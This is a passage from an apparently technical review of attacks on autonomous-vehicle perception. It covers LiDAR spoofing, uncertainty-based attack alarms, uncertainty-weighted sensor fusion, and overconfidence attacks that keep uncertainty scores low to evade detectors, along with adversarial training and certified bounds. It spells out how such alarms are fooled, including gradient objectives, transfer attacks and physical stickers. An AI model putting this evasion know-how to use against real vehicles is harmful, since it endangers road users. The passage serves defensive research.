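4. The network runs several times with Monte Carlo dropout, and the software computes the standard deviation of each cell's probability across the runs.
5. The attack detector flags cells whose spread is above a threshold based on clean data.

For example, if five runs give a cell probabilities of 0.92, 0.90, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.93, the standard deviation is 0.014. If the runs give 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.27, and the attack detector would probably flag the cell. Hallyburton and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could then check the area with a camera or radar, watch the LiDAR data over time, or plan more cautiously.

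The method scores every cell, whether or not an object detector has reported anything there, so it could in principle react to a removal attack. However, the experiments only tested attacks that add points.

The data came from the CARLA simulator, the nuScenes recordings of drives in Boston and Singapore, and a small ground robot driving indoors. The correct answers came from running the classical algorithms on the point clouds, so the results measure how well the network reproduces the classical map, not how well it matches an independent measurement of what the sensor could see.

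They trained some networks on clean data and others on spoofed data. The table gives precision and recall for networks tested on data from the same source as their training data:

| Data | Clean training and test | Spoofed training and test | Spoofed, with Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.85 |
| nuScenes | 0.92 / 0.84 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.73 |
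| Indoor robot | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

Under attack, precision stayed nearly the same as on clean data, but recall on nuScenes fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and to 0.73 with dropout. The paper nonetheless describes both measures as nearly identical to those on clean data. Recall is the share of the visible area that the network marks as visible. When it is low, the software treats some visible ground as hidden, so it would not flag an attack that erased an object there. The networks trained on spoofed data from CARLA or the indoor robot had lower recall in new environments than in their own. The one trained on the robot's data had a recall of only 0.55 on spoofed nuScenes data. The network trained on spoofed nuScenes data had higher recall in the other two environments than on nuScenes.

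There is much less evidence for the alarm itself. The paper's figures show an uncertainty map for a network trained only on clean data, and its uncertainty is clearly higher when false points are spread evenly over the scene. But the paper reports no detection rate, false alarm rate or AUROC, and gives no rule for how many flagged cells should trigger an alarm. Evenly spread points are also an easy case, because real objects don't look like that. Hallyburton and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could get past simple point filters by arranging false points in the shape of real objects, but they didn't test whether such an attacker could also get past their uncertainty alarm.

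### Training on attacks may silence the alarm

The network trained only on clean data became uncertain under attack, but its map was wrong. The network trained on spoofed data produced a good map. It isn't clear that one network can provide both a good map and a level of uncertainty that reveals the attack.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs labeled with the correct answers. The model learns from these inputs, so its epistemic uncertainty about them should fall. As the model gets better at handling an attack, its uncertainty is likely to become less useful for detecting that attack.

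The Duke paper claims that its approach resists known attacks and detects new ones. But the evidence for detecting new attacks comes from the network trained on clean data, for which every attack is new. The paper doesn't report whether a network trained on some attacks becomes uncertain under a different one. Researchers could test this by training a network on attacks that add scattered points, then attacking it by adding clusters or removing points.

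A missing alarm can be a problem even if the network has corrected for the attack, because the car's object detector uses the same point cloud and may not have had the same training. The object detector could report a ghost car while the visibility map is correct.

One way around the conflict is to run both networks, taking the map from the network trained on spoofed data and the alarm from the one trained on clean data. The difference between their maps could serve as another warning sign. This roughly doubles the computation, which may be affordable, since the Duke pipeline processed more than 50 point clouds a second. (The paper doesn't say how many dropout runs that speed includes.)

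Another option is to train a single network to be uncertain about attacks, as *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019) did for image classification. A prior network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, which can be narrow or wide, instead of one set of probabilities. The training used images attacked with FGSM as out-of-distribution inputs, so that the network would both resist and flag attacks. The tests used stronger iterated attacks designed with full knowledge of the detection method. This training removes the conflict for attacks like those in the training set, but an engineer still has to choose those attacks in advance.

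Adversarial training also benefits the alarm. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) reports, from both theory and experiments, that defending a model against misclassification also makes its uncertainty harder to manipulate under common attacks. A network trained on clean data might therefore react strongly to a naive attacker but make it easier for a knowledgeable one to suppress the alarm. I expect neither this network nor an adversarially trained one to give the better alarm against every attacker.

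Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Many LiDAR object detectors train on scenes that contain objects pasted in from other scenes, which is much like what a spoofing attacker does. Zhang, Panse and colleagues added simulated ghost cars to recorded drives and tested nine perception models. Models that did better on clean data tended to be easier to fool. In the hardest test with a stationary ghost, the attack succeeded 32% of the time on CenterPoint, an older model, and 54% on a newer model that combines eight frames.

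They suspect that the pasted objects taught the models to accept injected points as normal. As support, they report that adding a memory module to one model made it more vulnerable to ghosts in five of six settings and slightly less vulnerable to removal in all six. But the module also improved accuracy on clean data, and they didn't run the more direct test of retraining a model without pasted objects. An engineer who plans to rely on a LiDAR model's uncertainty should still find out whether the model was trained with pasted objects.

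### How well LiDAR uncertainty separates unknown objects

The Duke paper gives no error rates for its alarm, but published rates exist for a related task, detecting objects that a LiDAR model has never learned. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs*, Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner (2025) trained a network on 19 classes from SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled LiDAR scans, and left out rarer objects such as rubbish bins, placards and animals. They then measured how well uncertainty separated these unknown objects, none of which were attacks, from the known ones.

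The method represents each scan as an image with 64 rows and 1,024 columns and computes 32 features for every pixel. A Gaussian mixture model describes where the features of each class usually lie, using two bell-shaped distributions per class. The hierarchical version also treats the means and variances of these distributions as uncertain. It draws 20 plausible mixture models, classifies the pixel with each, and computes the entropy of the 20 results. The entropy is zero if all 20 results are "road" and 0.61 nats if 14 are "road" and 6 are "sidewalk".

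| Method | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.704 | 76.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.736 | 75.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.730 | 76.5% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.876 | 48.8% |
| Hierarchical Gaussian mixture | 0.911 | 40.1% |

The hierarchical method's false alarm rate is about 36 percentage points lower than the deep ensemble's. The plain Gaussian mixture already achieves about 28 points of that reduction, so most of the gain comes from modelling the features, not from the extra layer of uncertainty. Dropout and the ensemble were hardly better than the top softmax probability from a single run.

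A false alarm rate of 40% is still very high. In a scan with no empty pixels, it would mean about 26,000 false alarms. These rates are per pixel, however, and an attack detector may not need to flag 95% of the pixels in a ghost car to detect it. It could look for a compact group of uncertain pixels and ignore isolated ones. But false alarms can form groups too. The hierarchical method sometimes flagged fences, poles and cyclists, and the ensemble's errors often followed the boundaries between surfaces such as road and grass.

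Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner flagged the 5% of pixels with the highest uncertainty in their example maps. An alarm that applied this rule to each scan would flag pixels in every scan, even when there was no attack. The Duke method avoids this problem by using a fixed threshold taken from clean data.

It is also unclear whether epistemic uncertainty would keep its advantage against attacks. When Schweighofer and colleagues attacked image classifiers with FGSM and PGD, epistemic scores detected the attacked images less well than total or aleatoric scores did. Unlike a rubbish bin, a ghost car copied from a real recording may closely resemble the model's training data.

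### Letting uncertainty set the weights

An alarm has to distinguish an attack from fog, but sensor fusion may not need to, because the car should rely more on the LiDAR if the camera has become unreliable, whatever the cause. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a fusion module based on this idea, called UMoE.

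In UMoE, a camera model and a LiDAR model detect objects separately, each with ten dropout runs per frame. Each box gets two uncertainty scores, one for its class and one for its position and size. The second score is the total variance of the box coordinates across the runs, plus the variance that the model predicts. UMoE divides this sum by the size of the box so that nearby objects don't appear more uncertain just because their boxes are larger.

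Entropy alone doesn't work well for the class. If the LiDAR model gives a false box a confidence of only 0.05, the entropy is low because the model is fairly sure that there is no car. UMoE therefore compares each box with correct detections from a validation set:

$$\delta = \frac{\mu_u}{\mu_u + \max(0,\,u-\mu_u-\sigma_u)} \cdot \frac{\mu_s}{\mu_s + \max(0,\,-(s-\mu_s-\sigma_s))}$$

Here *u* is the box's entropy and *s* is its average confidence. *μ* and *σ* are the means and standard deviations of these values for correct detections. A typical correct box should score close to 1. If correct boxes have a mean entropy of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a box with an entropy of 0.5 gets a first factor of 0.5.

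The second factor seems to contain a sign error. As printed, it penalises any box whose confidence is below the mean plus one standard deviation, including the average correct detection. Changing −*σ*ₛ to +*σ*ₛ would start the penalty one standard deviation below the mean, which fits the paper's description better.

Camera and LiDAR scores aren't directly comparable because they have different ranges and respond differently to the same conditions. In dense fog, for example, position uncertainty rose sharply for false camera boxes but fell slightly for false LiDAR boxes. UMoE therefore uses a separate small "expert" network for each sensor. A gating network combines the experts' outputs and gives every box a new confidence. An existing fusion network, CLOCs, then pairs camera boxes with LiDAR boxes and produces the final list of objects.

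Lou and colleagues tested two attacks on recorded images from the KITTI driving dataset. One was PGD with *ε* = 4 on the usual brightness scale, and the other was a bright spot that imitated a light shining into the camera. They left the LiDAR data unchanged in both. The table shows average precision for cars of moderate difficulty, with two different LiDAR models:

| LiDAR model and fusion | Clean | PGD on camera | Blinded camera |
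|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND, without UMoE | 81.86 | 77.73 | 78.28 |
| SECOND, with UMoE | 81.87 | 77.82 | 81.80 |
| PointPillars, without UMoE | 81.80 | 75.41 | 78.28 |
| PointPillars, with UMoE | 80.47 | 77.82 | 80.31 |

The paper's headline gains, 3.17 points under PGD and 5.40 under blinding, are both for easy cars with PointPillars. With SECOND and moderate cars, UMoE recovered nearly all of the loss from blinding but only 0.09 of the 4.13 points lost to PGD. That 0.09-point gain was statistically significant over ten runs but would make no practical difference. The paper's largest gain, 10.67 points, came in natural dense fog.

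Giving the fusion network the uncertainty scores without the expert networks had mixed results. For moderate-difficulty cars with SECOND, it lowered average precision under PGD from 77.73 to 75.57. Under blinding, it raised average precision from 78.28 to 80.27, still below the full UMoE's 81.80. Adding only uncertainty scores to an existing fusion network could therefore make it less robust to some attacks.

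The ten dropout runs slowed the camera model from about 40 frames a second to 6, and SECOND from 24 to 11. Five runs gave most of the benefit. Pitropov and colleagues measured similar slowdowns for PointPillars. One ordinary run took 36 milliseconds, four dropout runs took 100, four ensemble members took 112, and their two-headed network took 45. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second allows 100 milliseconds per scan, so of the three uncertainty methods, only the two-headed network would leave much time for the rest of the driving software.

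### When the wrong sensor is more confident

Weighting by uncertainty helps only if the attacked sensor becomes less certain. The standard way to combine two independent measurements shows what happens otherwise. Each measurement gets a weight equal to one divided by its variance:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_C/\sigma_C^2 + x_L/\sigma_L^2}{1/\sigma_C^2 + 1/\sigma_L^2}$$

Suppose the camera places a car 30 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a spoofed LiDAR places it 10 metres ahead with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The LiDAR gets 99% of the weight, and the fused distance is 10.2 metres. A plain average would have given 20 metres, so weighting by uncertainty has increased the attacker's influence.

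UMoE learns its weights instead of using this formula, and it can also consider whether the camera detected a matching object. But boxes with low uncertainty were usually correct in its training data, so it learned to give them more weight. Lou and colleagues never attacked the LiDAR, so their results don't show how UMoE would handle a spoofed object detected with low uncertainty.

A related failure can occur when a car combines several estimates of its own position. *Drift with Devil* (2020) studied a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position and corrects the prediction with GPS and LiDAR measurements. The filter treats measurements too far from the prediction as outliers and rejects them. During parts of a simulated attack, false GPS signals pulled the estimate so far off that the filter rejected the correct LiDAR positions as outliers. Without those corrections, the error grew exponentially.

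More recent tests suggest that fusion often helps less than engineers might hope. Zhang, Panse and colleagues tested nine models, including LoGoNet, which combines camera and LiDAR features. When the simulated attack removed LiDAR points across a 20° sector, both LoGoNet and CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, missed the target vehicle every time. With a 60° sector, where the attack removes fewer of the points, LoGoNet missed it 68% of the time and CenterPoint 77%. Some of these misses may be poorly placed boxes, because the benchmark counts a vehicle as missed unless a predicted box overlaps the correct one by at least 70%. The camera clearly didn't make up for the missing LiDAR points, but the two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show exactly how much the images contributed.

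Cameras can be the weak point as well. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, attacking one sensor at a time. The eight camera attacks, which included blur and an extra lens in front of the camera, required no access to the model. Camera attacks of moderate strength severely reduced performance, while the three radar attacks did much less damage.

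Zhou, Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. The models rely heavily on detailed camera features, and many filter the sparse radar data or give it a low weight. This limits the harm from false radar data, but presumably also limits how much correct radar data can help when the camera fails. The study recommends estimating each sensor's reliability, checking the sensors against each other and adjusting their weights as conditions change.

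These weights may have to vary within a single frame. A laser that hides one pedestrian affects a narrow part of the point cloud, and ignoring the whole LiDAR would discard good data about everything else. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses between the camera, the LiDAR and a combination of both for each object, based on the reliability of the overall scene and evidence about that object. It was designed for problems such as bad weather and sensor failures, so an engineer would still need to test it against spoofing. The engineer should attack each sensor in turn and compare the fused result with the result from the untouched sensor alone. If the untouched sensor does better, the fusion is giving too much weight to the attacked one.

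## Attacks designed to lower the uncertainty score

Most of the attackers described so far wanted the perception model to give a wrong output and ignored its uncertainty. An attacker who knows that the car has an uncertainty alarm can also try to keep the uncertainty score low, which is called an overconfidence attack.

### The first exchange, in 2017

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin et al., 2017) presented one of the earliest attack detectors based on uncertainty. The detector runs each image through a classifier 50 times with dropout and uses the variance of the outputs as an uncertainty score. It combines this score with a density estimate, which measures how close an image's internal features are to those of training images in the predicted class. The combination had an AUROC of 0.93 on handwritten digits (MNIST), 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on photographs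 of house numbers.

Two months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017) published tests of ten such defences, including this one, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They rebuilt the part that uses variance alone. It detected 96% of adversarial examples from two weak attacks on MNIST, one of them FGSM, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

Ledda and colleagues later summarized this result incorrectly. They give the 96% figure for CIFAR-10 and say the detector rejects images whose variance is below the threshold. In Carlini and Wagner's paper, the figure is for MNIST and the detector rejects images whose variance is above the threshold. An engineer who built the detector from the summary would get one that rejects most clean images. Feinman and colleagues' own paper doesn't contain the 96% figure.

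The defence also did fairly well against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, detecting 75% of the tampered images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks to evade it. The defence still detected 60% of the images from their first attempt, which they attributed to a badly scaled objective. Their second attack optimised each image to get the same wrong class whichever units dropout switched off, because the variance is small when all the runs agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

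Evading the alarm required a larger perturbation, which Carlini and Wagner measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. On MNIST the average rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which a person might begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it grew fivefold, to 1.1, but remained invisible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, 1.1 amounts to about five brightness levels out of 255. Carlini and Wagner called this defence the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

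### Why an attacker can aim at the score

An uncertainty score is a function of the model's output, and the output is a function of the input. Entropy, variance and mutual information are all smooth formulas, so an attacker with access to the model can compute how each pixel affects the score, just as for the loss. In general form, the attacker looks for a perturbation *δ* that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; L_{\text{wrong}}(x+\delta) + \lambda\, u(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon$$

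where *L*<sub>wrong</sub> is small when the model gives the output the attacker wants, *u* is the uncertainty score, and *λ* sets how much the attacker cares about the alarm. Dropout makes *u* random, but the attacker can work with its average. An extra classifier on top of the score doesn't change the principle either. The logistic regression of Maag and colleagues, for example, is a smooth function of the entropy and the class probabilities.

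Some uncertainty scores are smooth in theory but vary so erratically in practice that the gradient is of little use to an attacker. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) worked around this problem to attack Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over their weights instead of a single set. They computed the attack on a Gaussian process classifier, whose uncertainty varies more smoothly, and then fed the tampered inputs to the Bayesian network.

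The high-confidence low-uncertainty attack searches for the smallest perturbation that raises the model's confidence in the wrong class above 95% without raising its uncertainty. The attack always fooled the Gaussian process, although the confidence sometimes reached only about 94.8%.

The Bayesian network then misclassified many of the same inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty, and it assigned high uncertainty to some that it classified correctly. By contrast, when it misclassified images from a strong conventional attack computed on an ordinary network, its uncertainty was usually high.

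Grosse and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence. They based this broad claim on five small two-class tasks, such as telling a 3 from an 8, with a substitute model fitted to only 750 examples. Later experiments on harder images mostly support their conclusion.

### Why the variance rises before it falls

A small example shows what an attacker must do to get both a wrong output and a low variance. A classifier with two classes is run twice with dropout. In each run, the true class's lead is its raw output, before the softmax, minus that of the wrong class. Suppose one run's lead is always 1 above the average of the two and the other's is 1 below.

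| Average lead of the true class | Its probability in the two runs | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.999 and 0.993 | 0.000008 |
| 4 (clean image) | 0.993 and 0.953 | 0.0004 |
| 0 (prediction about to flip) | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.053 |
| −4 | 0.047 and 0.007 | 0.0004 |
| −6 | 0.007 and 0.001 | 0.000008 |

To flip the prediction, the attacker has to reduce the lead from 4 to just below 0. The variance there is about 130 times its clean value, because the softmax is steepest near 0 and turns a small difference between runs into a large one. To return the variance to its clean value, the attacker must reduce the lead to −4, which is twice as large a change.

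Feinman and colleagues' own measurements show the same rise and fall. They ran two versions of an iterated attack on CIFAR-10. When the attack stopped as soon as the prediction flipped, the average perturbation was 0.48, and the variance was higher than on the original image in 83.4% of cases. When it continued well past that point, the average perturbation was 2.14, and the variance was higher in only 4.0% of cases. On MNIST the shares were 99.2% and 60.7%, so the longer attack often hadn't gone far enough to bring the variance back down to its original level.

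The density estimate helped with the longer attack because it fell for almost all of those CIFAR-10 images. But whether it fell depended on the attack. Feinman and colleagues found a lower density for 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images under one variant of a strong attack. Carlini and Wagner used another variant and a different network, and found a higher density than for the original image 80% of the time, even though the attack didn't target density.

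The pattern also appears in models that output their uncertainty directly. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested four of these, including an evidential network and a prior network. It ran PGD against the prediction alone and measured how well uncertainty separated clean images from attacked ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, guessing scores about 50 and the worst possible ordering about 31. On CIFAR-10, a model that estimates the density of its training data scored 67 at a small attack radius, 42 at a medium one and 31 at the largest, where nearly every attacked image looked more certain than the clean ones. The evidential network never did better than guessing.

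An attacker therefore needs little extra perturbation to evade the alarm if the original attack already pushed far past the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack needed 1.8 to 5 times as much perturbation as one that barely crosses the boundary. Grosse and colleagues compared theirs with an attack that already required 95% confidence. Adding the uncertainty condition barely changed the size of the perturbation, for example from 0.029 to 0.030 per feature for the digits 3 and 8.

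### Lowering uncertainty without changing the prediction

The long route past the peak is necessary only if the attacker wants a different output. Ledda and colleagues studied attackers who want to lower the uncertainty whether or not the prediction is right, and compared three objectives:

- **minimum variance**, which makes the repeated runs agree as closely as possible
- **a chosen wrong class**, which raises the average probability of the most likely wrong class, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack
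- **stabilising**, which raises the probability of whatever class the model already predicts

In the example above, stabilising moves the lead from 4 to 6. This is half the change needed to flip the prediction, and it reduces the variance to about a fiftieth of its original value.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and limited the change in each brightness value to a maximum of between 1 and 8 levels. Stabilising generally lowered both entropy and variance more than the other objectives. The wrong-class objective was weaker at first because it had to pass the peak in uncertainty, but it caught up in most cases. Accuracy didn't fall under the stabilising and minimum-variance attacks, so monitoring only the model's error rate would not reveal them.

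| Uncertainty method | Effect of the attacks |
|---|---|
| Dropout in training and use | Variance down to the order of 0.0001 at the largest perturbation |
| Dropout added after training | Higher variance to begin with, and harder to bring near zero |
| Deep ensemble of five | Variance down to the order of 0.000001, the least robust method |
| DUQ | Easy to attack, since changing the prediction also lowers the uncertainty |

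The ensemble's result surprised Ledda and colleagues, because ensembles usually do best in benchmarks without an attacker. A plausible explanation is that the attacker optimised against the same five members that the alarm used. Dropout draws new random networks each time, so the attacker can't optimise against the exact ones that will process the image. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble might be more robust, though it would need more computation.

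They also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images of classes the model had never learned, then gradually discarded the most uncertain images. Without an attack, they tended to discard the unfamiliar images first. As they perturbed the unfamiliar images more strongly, this order reversed. DUQ's score deteriorated quickly under small perturbations but remained somewhat useful under large ones, perhaps because unfamiliar images start too far from any class centre.

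The segmentation attacks were tested on a network with added dropout, using everyday photographs. The minimum-variance attack lowered the variance overall but left much of it along the edges of objects, where the label has to change abruptly. A more effective attack pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background, which lowered entropy and variance everywhere. Pushing the pixels towards a wrong label changed a large part of the segmentation map but didn't lower the uncertainty nearly as much.

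This is mildly good news for a frame-level alarm. The evidence is only two example images, but it suggests that a confident, wrong segmentation map is harder to produce than one that is only confident. A map that labels the whole street as one class would also stand out in the average class probabilities, which Maag and colleagues' attack detector uses.

A stabilising attack can do harm only when the model is already wrong or unsure about a frame. For example, a perception model might label a pedestrian in dark clothing as road, with high uncertainty. A small perturbation could remove the uncertainty without correcting the label. If the car weights its sensors by uncertainty, the perturbation would also make it give more weight to the camera's wrong label.

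*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that raises a model's confidence when its prediction is wrong and lowers it when the prediction is right, without changing the predicted class. In one example, the attacked classifier was more confident when it mistook a pair of binoculars for a tank than when it correctly identified an actual tank. Under the strongest attack on EfficientNet, a standard image network, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. The attack worked against softmax confidence, dropout and ensembles. The attacker must know each image's correct label, which limits large-scale use, but someone who only wants to keep an uncertainty alarm from going off can lower the uncertainty on every frame without labels.

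### Keeping the attack detector secret

Most of the results above matter only if the attacker knows about the attack detector, and Maag and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't. Knowing how a defence works can be enough to evade it, even without access to the trained network. Carlini and Wagner also tested this case, by training two networks on different parts of the data, computing the attack on one and trying it on the other. On MNIST, the attack evaded the dropout defence 90% of the time, and 98% of the time with a perturbation 15% larger.

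In the black-box version of Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, the attacker knows even less. They can only query the model for its predicted labels, and they compute the perturbation on other networks. The perturbation targets softmax confidence, whichever score the defender uses. Even when the attacker had full access to the model, attacking softmax confidence sometimes did more damage than attacking the defender's actual score. Hiding the choice of score may therefore give the defender very little protection.

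Keeping the perception model secret gives more protection. In these experiments, the attacker's networks were trained on similar data for the same task, and often had a similar design. The stickers that mostly failed on commercial cars were also transfer attacks, but the people who designed them had never seen the cars' perception systems. Anyone can buy a car and study it, though, so this protection is likely to weaken the longer a model stays in use.

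Carlini and Wagner attribute the strength of the dropout defence to its randomness. The defender can draw a new dropout pattern for every frame, so the attacker cannot know the pattern in advance. An attack that has to work for every pattern is about as hard to build as one that has to transfer to an unknown network, which takes roughly four times the perturbation on CIFAR-10. They considered randomisation the most promising direction they examined. An ensemble with fixed members lacks this advantage, a drawback to weigh against its better record on clean data.

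### Watching for scores that are too low

If clean frames rarely have a variance below 0.0001, a variance of 0.000001 is suspicious. Flagging frames whose variance falls below a minimum threshold could help with overconfident segmentation maps, and would also catch an attacker who simply minimises the score.

An attacker who knows about the lower threshold can aim for an ordinary uncertainty value instead. Grosse and colleagues' second condition is only that the uncertainty be no higher than before the attack. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* describes an attack from other researchers that gives each input a random confidence target, so that the scores as a whole look natural. This attack is less damaging than the extreme version but harder to notice. A lower threshold is still worthwhile against attackers who don't know about it.

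### Larger perturbations and physical limits

If evading the alarm takes a larger perturbation, another check might detect it. This has mostly not helped on small images, since the perturbation on CIFAR-10 was still invisible after a fivefold increase. No person checks the frames in a moving car, so the larger size helps the defender only if another check detects it or the attacker can't deliver a perturbation that large.

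All the experiments in this section changed pixel values or input features directly. An attacker outside the car has much less control. A sticker covers a small part of the image and has to keep working as the car moves. The laser that hid a pedestrian from a moving LiDAR scattered false returns, which is much less precise than placing each point at a position calculated from a gradient.

The rise and fall of the variance is a particular problem for physical attacks. A sticker on a distant sign covers only a few pixels, so its effect is weak at first and grows as the car approaches. If the model's output shifts gradually from correct to confidently wrong, it must pass through a stage where uncertainty is highest. The attack could then trigger the alarm during those few frames, even if the final frames looked normal. An attacker could try to optimize the sticker over the whole approach, as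 the dirty road patch attack did for steering, but keeping the uncertainty low throughout is a much stricter requirement than producing the wrong output at the end.

An attacker inside the car's network can start at full strength and skip the intermediate levels, as can malware in the sensor, which *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* examined in 2026. Physical limits are therefore a reasonable argument for using an alarm against stickers and lasers, though the argument still needs testing, but they are a poor reason to rely on one against intruders. They also don't help against tampering that needs no optimisation.

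### Adversarial training

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* gives a theoretical reason why adversarial training should protect a model's uncertainty as well as its predictions. Suppose there are two classes, and the true probability of the first is *z*. A model with ordinary training ideally learns to output *z*. If an attacker can shift the output by up to *β*, the best output under adversarial training is instead

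$$\alpha = z - \beta\,(2z - 1)$$

With *z* = 0.95 and *β* = 0.1, the model outputs 0.86 instead of 0.95, and its entropy roughly doubles, from 0.20 to 0.40 nats. An attacker who wants to bring the entropy down to a fixed level must therefore reduce it by more, but may still succeed. The paper presents its theory, which assumes two classes and an ideal equilibrium, as a guide rather than a guarantee.

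The experiments covered 23 adversarially trained models from a public benchmark, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, the researchers ran attacks to raise and lower the entropy, then measured the gap between the highest and lowest values they could reach. The smaller this gap, the less an attacker can manipulate the score. Excluding one model, the average gap on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 nats, where the largest possible entropy is 2.30. On ImageNet it ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91.

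The excluded model had the smallest gap, 0.15 nats. The paper marks this result as unreliable because the model's design hides its gradient, so the attack may have failed only because it had no usable gradient to follow. Among the other models, accuracy under attack was only a rough guide to the size of the gap. The model with the largest gap on CIFAR-10 kept 63.9% of its predictions correct under attack, compared with 52.5% for the model with the smallest reliable gap.

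The paper also tests attacks that make images of unfamiliar classes look familiar to the model. At the largest perturbation, the AUROC of five of the six models fell from 0.82–0.84 to 0.64–0.68, and that of the sixth fell from 0.84 to 0.35. (The table's caption calls these underconfidence attacks, but the text describes overconfidence attacks, and only those would lower the AUROC.) On handwritten digits, the AUROC fell by less than 0.1, but five of the six models were already poor at recognising digits as unfamiliar, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.78, so their resistance to the attack is of limited use.

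These results concern entropy from a single run. They do not show whether adversarial training would also protect the variance across dropout runs or the disagreement among ensemble members.

When Kopetzki and colleagues applied ordinary adversarial training to their four models, the predictions became more robust, but none of the models got better at detecting attacks on the prediction. This fits the earlier concern that a model trained on attacks reacts to them with less uncertainty. Adversarial training is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of attacks that do harm, but an engineer who adopts it should measure the detection rate again rather than assume it has improved.

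### Certified bounds

Adversarial training is only as good as the attacks that researchers have tried. A certified bound instead guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change a decision. Kopetzki and colleagues applied a method called randomised smoothing to the decision "familiar or foreign", which they made by comparing the uncertainty score with a threshold. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the majority verdict. If the noise has a standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of the copies, more than half, agree, the verdict can't change for any perturbation shorter than

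$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With *σ* = 0.1 and 99% agreement, *R* is 0.23.

The guarantee covers only the stability of the verdict, so a guaranteed verdict can still be wrong. The table gives the share of images whose verdict is both certified and correct at *σ* = 0.1. The familiar images come from CIFAR-10, and the foreign ones show house numbers. "With noise" means that the model was also trained on noisy images.

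| Model | Familiar, standard training | Foreign, standard training | Familiar, with noise | Foreign, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 83.2% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 97.5% |
| Density-based network | 23.6% | 99.3% | 63.3% | 93.4% |
| Network that imitates an ensemble | 63.7% | 27.9% | 68.6% | 86.3% |
| Evidential network | 53.2% | 54.9% | 58.9% | 92.9% |

The density-based network with standard training certified almost every foreign image correctly, but it also certified 74.9% of images wrongly. These are apparently the familiar images, since 74.9% and 23.6% add up to nearly all of them. An alarm built on this network would go off falsely on three out of four clean images, and small changes to the image would be mathematically guaranteed not to stop it. Training with noise helped three of the models. The evidential network and the one that imitates an ensemble improved on both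 kinds of image, and the density-based network gained far more on familiar images than it lost on foreign ones. But the best of them still certified 29.9% of images wrongly, which is far too many for use in a car.

The certified perturbations are also very small. For the network that imitates an ensemble, the average radius on familiar images was 0.26 after training with noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this allows every value to change by about 1.2 brightness levels out of 255. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.7, so a sticker is far outside the guarantee. More noise enlarges the radius, but at *σ* = 0.5 the same network certified only 45.1% of foreign images correctly. The software also has to process many noisy copies of each frame, which is difficult at 20 frames a second.

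Certified bounds could still suit a narrower task, such as guaranteeing that faint noise added by a network intruder can't prevent the alarm on a particular kind of input. For the alarm as a whole, randomizing the score and adversarially training the model are more practical today. Both make an overconfidence attack harder, but neither rules it out.

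## Spoofed readings that leave uncertainty normal

Many attackers can give the perception model a reading that a real scene could have produced. The uncertainty score then stays normal, so they don't need to push it down as an overconfidence attack does.

### Why high confidence can be correct

If 98% of the point clusters with a certain shape in a perception model's training data were cars, a well-calibrated model identifies such a cluster as a car with a confidence of 0.98. The training data normally contains no spoofed clusters, so this figure depends on the points coming from real surfaces. If an attacker injects a cluster with the same shape on an empty road, the model receives the same data and should report the same confidence, which is right for that data even though there is no car.

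Aleatoric uncertainty stays low because the spoofed data isn't ambiguous, and epistemic uncertainty stays low because the data resembles the training data. In principle, an engineer could correct the model's confidence for the chance of an attack. If half of all such clusters were fake, a confidence of 0.98 should become 0.49. But nobody knows that share in advance, and it depends on what attackers do.

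Peri and Wool's forged photograph of a stop sign is a simple example. In the cases below, the attacker changes a measured distance, adds or removes an object, or shifts the car's estimate of its own position.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the left and right images, and the difference, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects:

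$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

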